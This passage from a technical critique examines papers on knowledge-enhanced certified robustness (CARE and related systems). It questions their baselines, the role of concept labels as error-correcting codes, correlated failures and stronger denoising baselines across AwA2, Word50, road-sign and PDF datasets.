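They also write that CARE beats the baselines with only 10 concepts, which is true for unperturbed images but not at larger radii. At σ = 0.50 and radius 1.0, a single network trained on adversarial images certifies 56.8% of photographs, and CARE needs 50 concepts to exceed that. At radius 1.6, that network certifies 40.2%, more than the full system in the table. CARE regains the lead there only if its main classifier is trained similarly.

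The linear classifier is a baseline for the graph network. It takes the same outputs from the main classifier and the concept classifiers, but computes a weighted sum of them for each animal. It performs far worse than CARE, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning is necessary.

The comparison with the linear classifier is weaker than it looks, because that classifier must have ended up with poor weights after training. The main classifier's output is one of its inputs, so it could have matched the main classifier by giving every concept a weight of zero. Instead, it is 6.0 points less accurate on unperturbed images.

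Nor is the logic here beyond a linear classifier. If exactly one animal is present and the group rules are left out, a Markov logic network with CARE's attribute rules gives each animal the score

log score = log odds from the main classifier + sum over the animal's attributes of log[o + (1 − o)e⁻ʷ],

where o is the detector's probability for an attribute and w is the rule's weight. For a detector that outputs 0 or 1, the last term is exactly −w(1 − o). The whole expression is then a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs, and the rules only determine which weights are zero. Most of the 21.6-point gap between the linear classifier and CARE must therefore come from how the two were trained or from the graph network's greater flexibility.

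A better control would keep the graph network and its training but connect the labels at random. If accuracy stayed the same, the rules would add nothing to what the extra classifiers contribute. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test.

The multi-task system tests the effect of the extra labels without the rules. It is one network that learns the main labels and the concepts together. Its AwA2 results can't be used because they duplicate the linear classifier's. The mistake is probably in the multi-task results, since two other versions of the linear classifier have figures similar to the duplicated ones.

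Results differ on the other three datasets. The table again shows the version of CARE trained with noise alone, except for PDF files, where only one version exists.

| Dataset and setting | Single network | Same extra labels, no rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word50, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 68.8 |
| Road signs, σ = 0.50, radius 1.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| PDF files, seven changed features | 15.1 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

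The extra labels account for all or nearly all of the gain on road signs and PDF files in these settings, but for little of it on Word50. On Word50, however, the multi-task network predicts the word directly from the image, without using its own letter predictions. On unperturbed images at σ = 0.25, it gets 60.2% of letters and 49.2% of words right. If its letter errors were independent, it would get at least three of the five letters right in about 69% of words, and three correct letters are enough to identify a word on this list. The rules make it possible to combine the letter predictions, and a simple lookup in the word list could do part of this.

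### Attributes as an error-correcting code

AwA2 gives each kind of animal a fixed code of 85 ones and zeros, one per attribute, and each attribute detector predicts one digit of that code.

Engineers use such codes to send messages over unreliable connections. Six digits are enough to number 50 animals, but a single wrong digit can turn one animal's code into another's. With longer codes that differ in many places, a receiver can choose the code closest to the received digits. If any two codes differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct errors in fewer than d/2 places. Error-correcting output codes, used in machine learning for decades, apply the same idea by training one classifier for each digit.

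This would explain why accuracy keeps rising after the first few concepts. Ten attributes could distinguish most of the animals if the detectors made no mistakes. The others help because heavy noise causes many mistakes.

Each digit may also be easier to learn than the animal itself. Each animal has about 600 training photographs. An average attribute belongs to 18 of the 50 animals, so its detector has about 11,000 positive examples.

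The source of the gain is clearest on Word50. Any three letters identify a word on the list, so two words share at most two letters and differ in at least three positions. The letters alone are therefore enough to correct any single error, and usually two if the wrong letters don't point to the same word.

Errors are also harder to produce because the five letters occupy separate parts of the image. If fooling one letter classifier takes a change of l2 norm a, and each classifier depends mainly on its own letter, fooling two takes about 1.4a. An animal photograph has no such separation, so one change to the fur could affect many detectors.

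The road-sign attributes form a much poorer code, because 12 of the 20 apply to only one sign each. This is consistent with the small gains on that dataset.

In the AwA2 rules, each animal implies the attributes it has but not the absence of the others, so the rules use only part of the attribute code. Suppose the table gave tigers every attribute of lions plus stripes. A photograph of a tiger would then satisfy all the lion rules, and the stripes would count neither against "lion" nor in favour of "tiger". Two animals with an average number of randomly assigned attributes would differ in about 40 places, but only about 20 of these would count against the wrong animal. Unlike a system that applied the written rules exactly, CARE's graph network can learn from the training labels to use the attributes an animal lacks.

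If redundancy is the main cause of the gain, the meaning of the attributes matters only because it affects how well networks can recognize them. In support of this view, Yang and colleagues also report gains on MNIST, where they used random groups of digits.

A direct test on AwA2 would be to shuffle the attribute lists at random, so that each animal gets another's, and retrain all the detectors. The lists would differ from each other exactly as much as before, but "has flippers" might now apply to foxes. Any loss of accuracy would measure how much the real attributes help by being visible and shared by animals that look alike. Zhang and colleagues did not include this test.

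### How much room the baseline leaves

Gains also depend on how often the main classifier fails on its own. The next table compares each main classifier trained only with noise to the version of CARE that uses it. The last column shows the share of failures CARE removes.

| Dataset | σ | Radius | Main classifier | CARE | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word50 | 0.25 | 0 | 42.0 | 96.0 | 93% |
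| Word50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 68.8 | 66% |
| AwA2 | 1.00 | 0 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 68% |
| AwA2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40.8 | 78.2 | 63% |
| Road signs | 0.12 | 0 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 52% |
| Road signs | 0.50 | 0 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 12% |
| Road signs | 0.50 | 1.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 4% |

On unperturbed road signs with little noise, the baseline is already close to 98%, so CARE's gain in percentage points is small even though it removes about half of the failures. On Word50, the weak word classifier leaves room for a gain of 54 points.

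A large gain requires more than a weak baseline. At σ = 0.50 and radius 1.0, the road-sign classifier fails on nearly half of the images, and CARE removes only one in 23 of those failures. On AwA2, CARE removes most failures at the same radius, although the noise is twice as strong. This is probably because the animal detectors provide new evidence when the main classifier fails, while the sign detectors fail on the same noisy images. Road-sign images are also only 32 pixels wide, so strong noise may leave little detail for any detector to use.

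### When concepts fail together

If one perturbation or one pattern of noise misleads every classifier, the rules have no correct output to rely on. In the transfer test described in the section on CARE, Zhang and colleagues attacked 12 of the AwA2 classifiers one at a time, with perturbations of l2 norm 3.0, and most of the other classifiers lost little accuracy.

Accuracy is a crude measure here because an average attribute applies to 37% of the animals, so a detector that always answers "no" is right 63% of the time. The test also attacks one classifier at a time, so it measures how much the attack happens to affect the others. An attacker who wants to fool the whole system would search for a change that affects many classifiers.

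The certificates provide stronger evidence about random noise. If all the classifiers fail together on 5% of the noisy copies of an image, the system can't be right on more than 95% of the copies, however many concepts it has, so the certified radius can't exceed 1.64σ. At σ = 1.00, the full version of CARE trained with noise alone certifies 52.8% of AwA2 photographs at radius 2.4. The system must be right on more than 99% of the noisy copies of each of those photographs, so failures that it can't correct are rare on them. The main classifier alone certifies 17.2% of photographs at the same radius.

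An advantage of smoothing the whole pipeline is that the certificate does not assume the classifiers make independent errors, unlike the theorem of Gürel and colleagues on when rules improve accuracy. If the classifiers fail together, the pipeline classifies fewer noisy copies of the input correctly, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly.

### Wrong, missing and unhelpful rules

A false rule can make the system return a wrong label that no small perturbation changes, and the certificate for that label is still valid. Certified accuracy counts such an image as a failure, but in use nobody knows the true label, so users can't tell from the certificate whether the answer is correct.

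The damage from a false rule depends on whether the system still applies the rules after training. The systems with separate intervals do, so a false preventive rule can make them reject a real stop sign, just as a true one makes them reject a disguised speed-limit sign. CARE is less exposed because it also trains on the correct labels and can learn to ignore a rule that contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment with false rules, so how much this protects CARE is unknown.

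Missing rules seem less harmful, at least on AwA2. With 10 randomly chosen concepts, CARE keeps less than a tenth of its detectors and a small part of its rules. It still certifies more photographs than its main classifier alone at every noise level and every radius where either certifies any.

Concepts can also make results worse. For PDF files at the middle of the three noise levels, CARE certifies 91.1% of files against two changed features, while a single network certifies 96.1%, a difference of about 31 files. For road signs at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.6, the version of CARE trained with noise alone certifies 69.3% of images, while its main classifier certifies 70.0%, a difference of only about three images. In both cases the main classifier was already about as good as the concepts could make it, and the reasoning component added errors.

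Some labels may have no useful concepts. A rule can't separate two categories that share every listed attribute, and in COLEP's theorems such a rule adds nothing to the predicted gain. A developer could invent arbitrary groups, as for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but would then have to train detectors for groups whose members have no common appearance.

### Stronger baselines

Zhang et al. and Yang et al. both argue that purely data-driven methods have reached a bottleneck in certified robustness, and that adding knowledge can overcome it. The results in the CARE paper cast some doubt on this argument. On AwA2 at radius 2.0, training the network to give consistent answers on different noisy copies of an input raises certified accuracy from 22.8% to 36.0%, without rules or extra labels.

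The gains from better training and from rules also overlap. The same change adds 13.2 points to the main classifier alone but only 0.8 points to CARE, from 61.0% to 61.8%. On Word50 at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the main classifier trained on adversarial images is the best of the three on its own, at 24.8%, but CARE performs worst with it, at 63.0%. With the weakest main classifier, which certifies 8.0% alone, CARE reaches 68.8%. Adding the published gain to a stronger network's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy with rules.

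Much stronger networks now exist. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary image classifier. This method certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, compared with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. Zhang and colleagues cite it but don't use it as a baseline. The method's gain comes from large pretrained models, so it also draws on outside information, though not in the form of rules.

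Denoising could reduce the benefit of rules or the computation they require. Most of CARE's lead on AwA2 comes from recognizing animals in very noisy photographs, and a classifier that receives cleaned copies would leave fewer errors for the rules to correct. But the concept classifiers could use the same cleaned copies, so the system would need to denoise each copy only once, and a single large network could supply features to all 113 detectors. The key test would compare this system with its rules, the same system with randomly connected labels, and the denoised main classifier alone.

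The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Bo Li co-wrote the papers on KEMLP, CARE, COLEP and the first certified pipeline, and each paper has at least one more author in common with another of the four. Manginas and colleagues work separately, but they don't test whether rules improve a classifier.

The road-sign experiment would be the easiest for another group to repeat, because the images and networks are small and the code for both certified systems is public. The two papers also report baselines that can't both be typical. Training each network several times would show how much certified accuracy varies by chance, and whether a gain of one or two points from rules is larger than that variation.
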